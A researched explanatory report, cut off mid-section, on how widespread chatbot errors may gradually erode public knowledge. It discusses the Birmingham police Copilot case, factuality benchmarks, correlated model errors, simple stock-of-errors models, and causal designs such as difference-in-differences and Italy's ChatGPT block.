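# Measuring slow damage to public knowledge from widespread chatbot use

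## What is slow damage to public knowledge, and why is it hard to see?

Slow epistemic (knowledge-related) degradation is a gradual decline in how accurate or wide-ranging a society's knowledge is, or in how well people understand it, with no single event that marks the decline. Researchers began to connect it with chatbots after 2022, when large language models (LLMs) became widely available. LLMs are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and they underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. Many chatbot answers are accurate enough to use. Some are slightly wrong, incomplete or one-sided, and each of those usually does little harm. But more than a billion people use AI in late 2026, so even a rare kind of error occurs many times a day. The worry is that, over years, the errors and the habits people form around the answers will together damage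 science, education and public debate.

### One error, followed from answer to record

A well-documented example comes from Birmingham, England. In October 2025 a safety advisory group, which advises the local council on crowd safety at sports grounds, considered whether fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match at Aston Villa. On 24 October, West Midlands Police gave the group a written report that listed Maccabi's most recent match in Britain as one against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, which never took place. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, examined the report as chief inspector of constabulary, and an interviewee told him that the false line came from a Microsoft Copilot search.

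So somebody in the force took the answer as fact, and it went into an official document that the safety group's chair had said the group would use to reconsider the ban. An officer also told Cooke that the force had drawn its main messages to the media from the same document. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, adds that some of the force's claims about earlier disorder in Amsterdam also began with a Copilot query. Senior officers repeated those claims to the safety group and the committee.

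Cooke had about 200 documents and 20 interviews to work from, but the origin of the error was still hard to establish. The chief constable denied for weeks that the force had used AI. When he corrected himself, Microsoft could not reproduce the answer, Gizmodo reported.

Few errors get an inquiry like this, and many are harder to check than a football fixture. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude to summarise a study. The summary said the study had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study actually analysed poems that community groups had written about environmental change, not memory. Illingworth noticed the error because he had written the study. Careful editing does not always catch such errors either. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, reports that his published book contained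 AI-invented quotations. After five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, 26 quotations still failed to hold up. People told these stories because they had caught the errors, so the stories show that such errors can survive, but not how often they do.

### Where plausible errors come from

An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that this procedure is the same whether the continuation is true or false. A wrong answer is therefore as fluent as a right one. For example, an abstract about poetry and memory might well contain a percentage, so an LLM can write "27%" there even if the figure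 is false.

They also describe how chatbots change what the reader receives. A search engine returns a list of documents for the reader to compare, while a chatbot returns one finished answer that may hide disagreements between sources. The reader can still check the sources, but is less often prompted to.

Their further claim, that larger models gain fluency without gaining validity, is harder to accept as a guide to how often chatbots err, because developers add search tools and further training, and accuracy has risen. The way an LLM works explains why its errors look plausible but doesn't determine how often it makes them.

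### Careless speech

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) give the fullest account of the worry. They call confident, plausible chatbot text that lacks due care for truth "careless speech". They attribute the carelessness to the design choices of the companies that build the program, not to any intention in the program itself.

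Their definition has two conditions. First, the text must answer a prompt that calls for facts, and an average user could reasonably take it as true. Even a question about the best way to cook a steak qualifies, since the answer has to refer to real techniques. Second, the text must have at least one of several failings. It may be inaccurate, for instance by giving a wrong birthplace or inventing a political scandal. It may draw on a single school of thought where several exist, be correct but omit context the reader needs, or give no sign of uncertainty where there is reason for doubt. It may also give no references, cite works it isn't based on, or summarise a real source wrongly.

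Several of these failings involve no false statement. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. ChatGPT recommended one study as the most relevant and described it as peer-reviewed, but did not mention that the journal had retracted it in 2017. A test that marks single statements true or false could pass this answer because the problem was an omission.

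Wachter and colleagues distinguish two harms of careless speech. The first is immediate and happens when a person reads it and forms a false belief. The second is collective and builds up as people repeat such text, publish it and use it to train new models. Society gradually loses shared knowledge and the rigorous procedures it uses to test claims. They also expect homogenization, because a system that favours frequent strings of text will pass on majority accounts more often than minority ones.

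They say the collective harm is hard to measure for several reasons. It is immaterial, so there is no injury or financial loss to count. It falls on groups and institutions, and becomes apparent only over time. The individual errors are subtle enough that it may take an expert to find them, and experts have limited time. They also concede that observers can reasonably disagree about whether a given answer is careless speech. Two teams counting cases could therefore apply the definition in good faith and report different totals.

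Their best example of how small harms accumulate is the Scots-language Wikipedia, which did not involve a chatbot. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote most of it by translating English sentences word by word with a dictionary. Each entry did little harm, but together they gave the false impression that Scots is English in a funny accent. Few people visited the site, so few corrected it.

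The case for collective harm from LLMs themselves rests on reasoning from their design and on analogies like this one. Wachter and colleagues did not measure whether public knowledge had declined, and they say a full accounting of the harms was not yet possible. Their examples come from the chatbots of 2023 and early 2024. Their definition has held up better than some of their technical claims, such as the claim that many models cannot produce references based on sources.

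### The comparison with social media

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, October 2026) draws on the study of feeds and platforms. On social media, every post in a feed can be acceptable while the feed as a whole stays narrow for years, and a reviewer who checks posts one at a time will miss this. Li, Jiang and Liu suspect that something similar can happen with AI systems, and they give three reasons why it would be hard to notice.

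Slow damage to public knowledge is hard to see for three reasons. First, a gradual change in how readily a person considers other views leaves no record that can be copied and inspected, as a dangerous answer can. Second, the cause is hard to identify because people's own beliefs and circumstances shape both what they ask a chatbot and what they do with the reply. Li and colleagues mention a four-week randomised trial of chatbot use in which the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the outcomes, while people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse. Heavier use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Third, the damage is hard to measure because researchers must choose an outcome, a starting point and a period, and an average over all users can hide harm to a subgroup.

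Li and colleagues treat social media as a source of mechanisms to investigate, and say that low visibility does not make a harm less significant. However, a harm that nobody has detected may be hidden, or it may not exist. Difficulty in measuring a harm is a reason to design better studies, but it is not evidence that the harm does or doesn't exist.

### Error uptake, displaced effort and narrowing

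Much of the discussion so far has been about false or misleading answers, but Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that correct answers can do damage too. He highly values "reflective knowledge", which means holding a true belief and understanding the reasons for it. Someone who gets reliable answers from an LLM has less incentive to work out the reasons.

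Hila calls this a local epistemic threat when individuals hand their learning and reasoning to an LLM, and a global epistemic threat when so many people do it that a society's stock of knowledge becomes less well justified. He expects each threat to worsen the other. If enough individuals lower their standards, the common stock weakens, and once lower standards are normal, each individual feels less pressure to exceed them. This is a philosophical argument without data, and Hila allows that the process could slow, since people may gain a new incentive to reason for themselves if reliable knowledge stagnates.

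He treats the spread of errors as a related but distinct problem, and that separation is worth keeping. Damage can come by three routes:

- Error uptake: a person or document accepts a false statement from a chatbot and keeps it. The line about West Ham is an example.
- Displaced effort: a chatbot does the work through which a person would have learned, whether or not its answer is right.
- Narrowing: people or documents come to rely on a smaller range of claims, sources or topics, even if every remaining claim is true.

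Evidence of damage by one of these routes is not evidence of damage by another. A count of invented references in journals does not show whether students understand less algebra, and a classroom experiment in which pupils learn less does not show that they believe anything false. Damage by one route can even increase as damage by another decreases. As chatbots become more accurate, error uptake should fall, but by Hila's argument displaced effort may rise, because people have better reason to leave the work to them.

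### Compared with what?

People made mistakes before chatbots existed, so any count of errors must be compared with a baseline, the level of an indicator before chatbots were widely used. For citations, the baseline error rate is already high. Systematic reviews have found errors in roughly one in four references in medical journal articles, according to researchers quoted in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. If a new audit found errors in 30% of such references, the excess rate, which is the observed rate minus the baseline, would be about 5 percentage points. The other 25 points would not be due to LLMs.

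Citations were often inaccurate before generative AI, but fabricated ones are a different problem, as Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Nature. Some references were fabricated before generative AI too. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) documents eight journal articles that used a phantom reference to support statements unrelated to it.

The origin of a false reference can be unclear. Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh has come across multiple citations of an article he never wrote, which the university's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026) treats as an AI invention. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (2025) discusses a nonexistent work attributed to Williamson and a colleague, which had gathered 43 citations in Google Scholar, as a reminder that ghost references are older than LLMs. The study summarised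 in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* found that a chatbot may generate the same false reference many times because it recombines real authors, journals and keywords in predictable ways. People may also copy the reference from one another's bibliographies, and a citation count alone cannot distinguish this copying from repeated generation by chatbots.

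A baseline describes the past, while the counterfactual is what would have happened over the same period without chatbots. Researchers have to estimate the counterfactual because nobody can observe it. It can differ from the baseline because things other than chatbot use also change. The researchers in CIDRAP's article name two rival explanations for a recent rise in fake references: more activity by paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers) and changes in which journals the database covers.

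The Birmingham case shows how hard it can be to tell what would have happened without an AI tool, even for one decision. The safety group advised the ban on 16 October, eight days before it received the report with the imaginary match. On those dates alone, the group's original decision would have been the same without the mention of that match. But Cooke thought that the inaccuracies would already have been in the minds of the police commanders who recommended the ban, and the Home Affairs Committee traced other claims to Copilot. Cooke also concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force. Officers looking for evidence of danger might have found other faulty evidence without an AI tool.

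### The sceptical case

A sceptic could point out that if the share of chatbot answers that are false falls faster than use grows, the total number of false answers shrinks. Models have improved considerably since 2023, and according to Digital Humanities Now, newer models' ability to search the web helps reduce invented citations. But improvement is uneven. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published its own articles on them. Because the questions concerned claims that were already misleading people, the result is a poor guide to ordinary use, but it shows that models may still give misinformation after a correction is published.

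Chatbots also correct human errors. A person who asks one about a rumour may end up with a more accurate belief, and a writer who checks a draft with one may remove a mistake before publishing it. These benefits are at least as hard to observe as the harms, since the published text doesn't show which errors were removed. A study that counts only the errors chatbots introduce would find damage even if public knowledge were improving.

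Earlier warnings about Wikipedia and search engines had some basis, as Scots Wikipedia shows, but were too gloomy as general forecasts. Critics warned that an encyclopedia anyone could edit would fill up with falsehoods, and that people with search engines would stop learning things for themselves. But Wikipedia became good enough for AI developers to treat it as high-quality training text, and search engines gave ordinary readers access to documents they could never have found in a local library.

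How far that history applies to chatbots depends partly on how people find and correct errors. A mistake on Wikipedia is on a public page, where any reader who knows better can correct it for everyone who comes later. A chatbot's mistake usually appears in a private conversation, so a user who spots it corrects it only for themselves.

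## Why do tests of single chatbot answers miss these harms?

Most chatbot mistakes occur in private conversations, so researchers usually measure error rates by asking chatbots questions themselves and marking the replies. This kind of test, called a per-answer benchmark, scores each answer separately and doesn't observe what people do with it. The error rate is useful because chatbots can't spread errors they don't make. But the number of false statements that people come to believe, or that end up in documents, also depends on several factors that a benchmark doesn't measure.

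### How a factual benchmark works

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is one of the easiest of these tests to follow. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was built. An annotator wrote a question with a single answer that would not change over time, and linked to a web page that supported the answer. One example is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", with the reference answer Michio Sugeno. The annotator then checked four replies from OpenAI models and kept the question only if at least one was wrong. A second annotator answered the question independently, and it stayed in the set only if the two answers matched. This left 4,326 questions.

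To test a model, a researcher asks it each question and has another LLM grade the reply against the reference answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

Wei and colleagues then turn the marks into an F-score, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). This is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions that the model answered correctly (*a*) and the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly (*b*). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had *a* = 28.9% and *b* = 44.5%, so its F-score was 35.0. GPT-4o had a similar F-score of 38.4, but it gave wrong answers to 60.8% of the questions, compared with 36.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which declined far more often. For anyone worried about false beliefs, that difference matters more than the F-score. Wei and colleagues also describe an alternative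 score that deducts points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, a model must get more than 90% of its attempts right to finish above zero.

The reference answers are not perfect either. A third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, and comparing those answers with the reference answers revealed real faults in about 3% of the questions, such as ambiguous wording or disagreement between reputable sources.

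### Where models stood in 2026

Google's successor to this test, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), has 1,000 questions with corrected answers and a better balance of topics. Testers run it without search tools, so it measures what a model can recall. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Small changes in procedure can change such scores a lot. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs the *SimpleQA Verified* benchmark independently. According to its page on the benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions when given no further instructions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI added an instruction to guess, and the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%. The new scores are a fairer comparison of how much the models can recall, but they are less useful as a guide to harm because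 they no longer separate models that would normally admit ignorance from those that would normally invent an answer.

Another benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* from October 2026, keeps that difference. Its net score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest "hallucination rate", 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct, so a model can lower it by declining questions it would get wrong. Argon's net score was not among the top three, and the published figures imply that it answered at most about half the questions correctly. Ranking by accuracy would therefore put a different model first than ranking by caution.

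The questions behind the 22% figure are deliberately hard, and Artificial Analysis had removed those that most models could already answer, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary answers are wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, is closer to everyday use. In it, the share of ChatGPT replies with at least one major incorrect claim falls from 20.6% for GPT-4o to 11.6% for the faster version of GPT-5 and 4.8% for GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode.

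Users may not get the version that earned the published score. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave the model's best result across all effort settings, which control how much work it does before replying. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune that OpenAI did not always explain in the accompanying technical document how it had run the tests.

### The audit by the EBU and the BBC

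*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the strongest evidence on single chatbot answers about news, from an audit that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 real audience questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Professional journalists rated 2,709 replies for accuracy, sourcing, context and separation of fact from opinion, and for whether the chatbot had added slant.

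They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the replies. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its replies, mostly because of its sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Some errors were basic. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the four assistants named him as the current pope in at least one reply, and Copilot did so in a reply that also gave the date of his death.

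The audit has advantages over SimpleQA because the replies were long, the judges knew the subject, and an answer could fail for what it left out. But the 45% is not a rate of false answers, since a true statement with a bad link could count as a significant issue. The broadcasters were judging products that compete with them and use their work, and they asked each assistant to use the broadcasters' sources where possible, which most users would not do. The audit also had no comparison group, so it is hard to say whether the chatbots left anyone worse informed than a search engine or skimming headlines would have.

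Even then, the assistants showed signs of improvement. For the BBC's questions alone, the share of replies with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The comparison is rough because it rests on 362 replies in the first round and 237 in the second, and the BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round but free versions in the second.

No repeat of the audit seems to have appeared in 2026. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures, which describe models now several generations old. The nearest thing to an update is a smaller British project, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in which fact-checkers put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the replies to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were reliable,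 and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some had subtler weaknesses, such as presenting outdated figures as current or describing a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations.

### More accurate answers, more errors

An accuracy score does not depend on how many people use the chatbot. The following invented figures show how much that can matter.

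| | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers per day | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 10% | 3% |
| Wrong answers per day | 10 million | 30 million |
| Share of answers that users accept (uptake) | 20% | 50% |
| Errors accepted per day | 2 million | 15 million |
| Correct answers accepted per day | 18 million | 485 million |

A benchmark would correctly show a large improvement in this example. But because use has grown tenfold, the number of wrong answers still triples. People have also become more trusting, so the number of errors they accept rises from 2 million to 15 million. Something similar may have happened with references, since the rise in fabricated references that CIDRAP reported took place while models were getting better.

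The last row shows that if people accept true and false answers equally often, the share of accepted answers that are false falls from 10% to 3%. An individual user therefore has better information on average, but a journal editor or fact-checker who must find errors one by one has far more to find. Both the share and the number of errors are valid measures, and researchers have to choose between them according to the harm they are studying.

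The count also leaves out how many errors people would have accepted without chatbots, when they would often have asked someone else or looked elsewhere. Suppose the billion questions in the later period would otherwise have gone to sources that were wrong 5% of the time, and people would have accepted half of those wrong answers too. They would then have accepted 25 million errors a day instead of 15 million, so the chatbots would have reduced the total.

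*AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The test covered only one kind of falsehood, but counting chatbot errors alone would not have shown how chatbots compare with search engines.

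Real figures for chatbot use are less dramatic than the invented ones, but they are rising. The Reuters Institute's international survey found that 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier (Advanced Television, *Trust in news hits record low*, 2026). If each person asks the same number of questions, the error rate has to fall by 30% to keep the number of wrong answers level. The BBC's rate of significant issues fell by 27% between its two rounds, so a similar improvement could roughly offset this growth in use. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom found that one in five people used AI to access news (Ponsford, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, 2026).

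### Do people notice the errors?

Uptake is harder to measure than use, and most available figures are self-reported. BBC research quoted by the EBU found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Neither figure measures uptake, because someone who trusts summaries in general may still doubt a particular one, and someone who never clicks may already know enough to recognise a mistake.

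More direct evidence comes from people who were trying to judge the answers. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), human evaluators assessed replies from several anonymised LLMs in three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. They often conflated qualities that the forms asked them to rate separately, such as correctness, relevance and grounding in evidence. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency and structure, and let well-formed wrong answers pass.

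That is worrying, because the evaluators had been asked to look for faults and ordinary users have not. But the study doesn't show how much of the change was due to difficulty, because Oliveira and colleagues changed the rating forms as well as the tasks between rounds, and the evaluators may have grown tired. Short questions seem to cause less trouble. When the third annotator checked 1,000 SimpleQA questions, Wei and colleagues found only six answers that contradicted the source the annotator had cited.

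If evaluators miss errors in long answers, audits that rely on human judges will understate the error rate, especially for the errors that are hardest to spot. Those are also the errors users are most likely to accept.

An automatic grader following SimpleQA's rules can mark a reply correct even if it adds a false detail, as long as the reply contains the reference answer and the detail does not contradict it. SimpleQA also cannot catch omissions like the missing retraction in the soy example, because each question has one short answer and there is no context for a reply to leave out.

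### Errors that stay

A person who accepts a chatbot's error may believe it for a minute or for decades. Full Fact's title describes a chatbot that was wrong on Sunday and right on Monday. A benchmark run on Monday would record a correct answer, but a person who asked on Sunday would still have the wrong one unless they had reason to ask again.

A simple equation separates the errors that arrive from those that remain. Let *S* be the stock of false statements that people or documents have taken from chatbots and still hold, *U* the number of new errors accepted each day, and *c* the fraction of the stock that people correct each day. Then:

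change in *S* per day = *U* − *cS*

The stock stops changing when corrections equal new errors, which happens at *S* = *U*/*c*. In the invented example, 15 million errors arrive each day. If people correct 1% of the stock per day, the stock levels off at 1.5 billion errors. If they correct only 0.5%, it levels off at 3 billion, even though the chatbot's answers are no worse.

The equation also shows why a better model may not bring a quick improvement. Suppose the stock is 500 million errors, people correct 1% of it a day, and a new model cuts the inflow from 15 million to 10 million errors a day. People correct 5 million a day at first, so the stock still grows by 5 million a day, and it eventually levels off at 1 billion. The stock would rise for months even though the new model scored better on every benchmark.

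The equation is a simplification. People forget most trivia, which removes an error from the stock just as a correction does, whereas a false line in a published document can last as long as the document. A serious estimate would need separate stocks, each with its own *c*, and would have to account for copying. If each error produces new copies at a rate *k* per day, the stock levels off at *U*/(*c* − *k*), but it never levels off if *k* is at least *c*. The equation also counts a wrong date for a pop album the same as a wrong statement of the law. But even the simplest version needs a value for *c*, and a per-answer benchmark cannot supply one because the test ends when the grader has marked the reply.

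### Errors that models share

People often protect themselves from a mistaken source by consulting others. How well this works depends on whether the sources make the same mistakes.

Three sources that each answer yes-or-no questions wrongly 10% of the time would each score 90% on a per-answer benchmark, whether they err independently or always together. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7% of the time and all three are wrong 0.1% of the time, so a person who follows the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the three always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and asking three sources is no better than asking one.

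Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often real models make the same mistakes. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models and the other from 349. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option. The average was 60% in the smaller collection, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%, and 42% in the larger one, where it would give about 13%.

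Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, as one would expect. But more accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies and, where they had the data, shared designs. They mention a study by Goel and colleagues that used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that pattern still holds, then as models improve, a person who checks one chatbot against another will encounter fewer errors, but the second chatbot will be less likely to expose those that remain.

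The 60% is how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often they err on the same questions, so it can't simply replace the 2.8% or the 10% in the example above. Some of the agreement may not be error. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong, which would make accurate models in particular look alike. Some wrong options are also tempting to people, and the multiple-choice results include no human group for comparison. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current ones is uncertain.

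Shared errors can affect benchmarks too. Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers and found that this inflated the scores of models less accurate than the reference model, because any mistake they shared with it counted as correct. SimpleQA largely avoids this by giving the grader a reference answer that people have checked. The problem is harder to avoid for open-ended questions, where nobody has written a reference answer.

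### Could better benchmarks close the gap?

A defender of benchmarks could accept much of this and reply that the tests are just too simple. Developers and researchers already have more realistic tests, which fill some of the gaps.

Long-form tests can catch faults that SimpleQA cannot. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked 53,090 web addresses cited by ten models and research agents. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses had probably never existed, because they did not work and a large web archive had no copy of them. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of dead links fell below 1%. The test checked only whether each page existed, though, and a working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

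Longer answers are harder to score fairly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from HealthBench, a health conversation test in which graders mark replies against criteria written by doctors. A longer reply can meet more of the criteria, so a model can gain points by writing more without being more useful. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length.

The same document describes tests in which a simulated user reacts to each reply, which can expose problems that appear only after many turns. But a simulated user does not leave with a belief, repeat it to a colleague or put it in a report, so these tests do not measure the uptake rate.

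Another of OpenAI's tests uses conversations in which real users flagged a factual error. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors on these than its predecessor did. OpenAI warns that the cases are unusually error-prone and that the rates do not describe normal use. The test also excludes errors that no user noticed, which are the ones most likely to last.

The most promising option is to include people in the test and score what they believe afterwards. Researchers could give participants a set of questions, let some use a chatbot and others a search engine, and mark their final answers. A second quiz a month later would show how many of the errors had survived. This would measure uptake and persistence, and compare chatbot use with what people would have done otherwise. But it would be an experiment on people, with the usual difficulties of recruiting them, keeping them in the study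 and making the task resemble ordinary life. Researchers would also still need data on chatbot use to estimate the total effect on society.

A perfect measure of error would still cover only error uptake, because displaced effort and narrowing can do damage even when every answer is correct.

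## Which study designs can separate the effect of chatbots from everything else?

Studies of slow damage have to follow people or documents over time and estimate what would have happened without chatbots. They differ mainly in whether they base that estimate on the past, other people, other tasks, or a group randomly assigned not to use chatbots. Each choice depends on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

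### Before and after 2022

The simplest design is a time series. A researcher takes several years of data on an indicator from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, extends the trend forward, and compares the projection with what happened.

Suppose the average test score in a group of schools falls from 70 to 66 over the two years after they adopt chatbots. A before-and-after comparison gives an effect of −4 points. But if scores had already been falling by one point a year, the old trend would have taken them to 68, leaving a drop of 2 points to explain. Chatbots might explain that drop, but so might a new curriculum, the after-effects of pandemic school closures or a change in which pupils sit the test. To attribute the drop to chatbots, the researcher has to assume that nothing else changed the trend at the same time.

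This assumption is easiest to accept when an indicator was steady for years and then changed sharply, which is why a pre-2022 baseline can work well for audits of fabricated references. Slow damage is harder to measure this way because people took up chatbots over several years and the harm is supposed to build up gradually, so there may be no sharp change to find. The estimate then depends heavily on which years the researcher counts as normal. A baseline that includes 2020 and 2021 can give a very different answer from one that stops in 2019.

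### Difference-in-differences

A comparison group can remove some of the other causes. Difference-in-differences compares the change in an exposed group with the change in an unexposed group over the same period. Suppose the schools above have neighbours that did not adopt chatbots:

| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schools that adopted chatbots | 70 | 66 | −4 |
| Other schools | 70 | 69 | −1 |

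estimated effect = (66 − 70) − (69 − 70) = −4 − (−1) = −3

If a harder exam lowered scores by one point everywhere, the subtraction removes that drop. The two groups can start at different levels, but they need parallel trends. Under this assumption, as *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) describes it, the average gap between the groups would have stayed constant without the treatment. The assumption would fail if, for example, struggling schools bought chatbots sooner and would have slipped further behind even without them.

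Researchers usually check whether the gap was steady before adoption. This check is useful, but *Fused Extended Two-Way Fixed Effects for Difference-in-Differences With Staggered Adoptions* (2023) notes that trends that were parallel before a treatment may not stay parallel afterwards, and that nobody can directly test whether they do.

The usual check can also miss a problem large enough to matter. *Investigating Impacts of Health Policies Using Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2023) examines whether an online consultation system changed how many antibiotics doctors prescribed. In the year before the late adopters took up the system, their prescribing differed from the expected trend by only 0.4 items per 1,000 patients per month. This was not statistically significant (p = 0.251), so many researchers would have checked no further. But when the analysts assumed that this small drift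 continued in a straight line, the estimated effect was no longer significant in any period after adoption.

*Beyond Parallel Trends* proposes handling a gap that was already changing by projecting its path forward and using the projection as the counterfactual. If the adopting schools had been losing one point per period relative to the others, the estimated effect in the example would shrink from −3 to −2. This method assumes that the earlier drift would have continued, rather than that the gap would have stayed constant. Because the effect of slow damage is likely to be small, the choice between these assumptions could determine the result.

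### When people adopt at different times

Schools and countries adopted chatbots at different times. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022), a review of the method, covers multiple periods and varied timing among the main complications. These are especially difficult to handle when a harm grows over time. In another invented example, chatbots lower a school's score by 1 point in the first year and by a total of 4 points by the second, and nothing else changes.

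| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School A, adopts in 2023 | 70 | 69 | 66 |
| School B, adopts in 2024 | 70 | 70 | 69 |

Comparing the schools between 2022 and 2023 gives the right answer, because A's score fell by 1 point and B had no chatbots yet. Between 2023 and 2024, B's score fell by 1 point and A's fell by 3. A researcher who uses A as the comparison group for B gets −1 − (−3) = +2, so chatbots appear to raise scores although they lowered them in both schools.

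Econometricians call this a forbidden comparison, and the standard regression can include many without the researcher noticing. *Good Controls Gone Bad* (2024) describes a remedy by Callaway and Sant'Anna, which breaks the data into two-group, two-period comparisons. The researcher can then compare each new adopter only with schools that have not yet adopted. In the example, this method gives the correct estimate of −1 for School A in 2023. It cannot estimate the effect in 2024, when A's loss reaches 4 points, because every school has chatbots by then.

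### Tasks that chatbots do well and badly

A researcher who cannot find people unexposed to chatbots can look for tasks on which chatbots don't affect people's performance. If pupils got worse at writing essays, which chatbots do easily, but not at handling laboratory equipment, a general cause such as absence from school would be a poor explanation. The researcher again has to assume parallel trends, this time between performance on the two tasks, and that chatbots don't affect performance on the second.

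A simple design compares how different online forums changed after a chatbot's release. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites work by Burtch and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT's release reduced the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a programming forum, but not on Reddit, which covers many topics. This difference suggests that ChatGPT, rather than a general loss of interest in forums, caused the drop.

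*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) applies the idea to single words. For each word that ChatGPT favours, the researchers combined other words whose use had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release into a "synthetic" version of the favoured word. The gap between the real and synthetic words after the release is the estimated effect on how people speak. The method assumes that ChatGPT did not affect the comparison words. The researchers consider this the hardest assumption to meet, because ChatGPT could in principle shift all language. They excluded close synonyms and kept only words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses. But if chatbots changed everyone's vocabulary a little, the estimate would still leave out that shared change.

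The same thing can happen with skills. Pupils who save an hour on essays may spend it in the laboratory, so the gap between the tasks overstates the harm to writing. Or they may lose the habit of concentrating and do worse at both. The list of tasks that chatbots do badly also keeps getting shorter.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

People usually choose whether to use chatbots, so researchers look for events that changed access for reasons unrelated to the users. In the best-known case, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 over privacy concerns. Italians regained access four weeks later. Two research teams used GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare programmers in Italy with those in other European countries, and reached different conclusions.

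Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before Italy's ChatGPT block and four after it. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italians' code, although Italians resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced users did better without ChatGPT, but their advantage shrank after the first two working days. In those two days, they were about 10% more likely to record any productive activity, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes.

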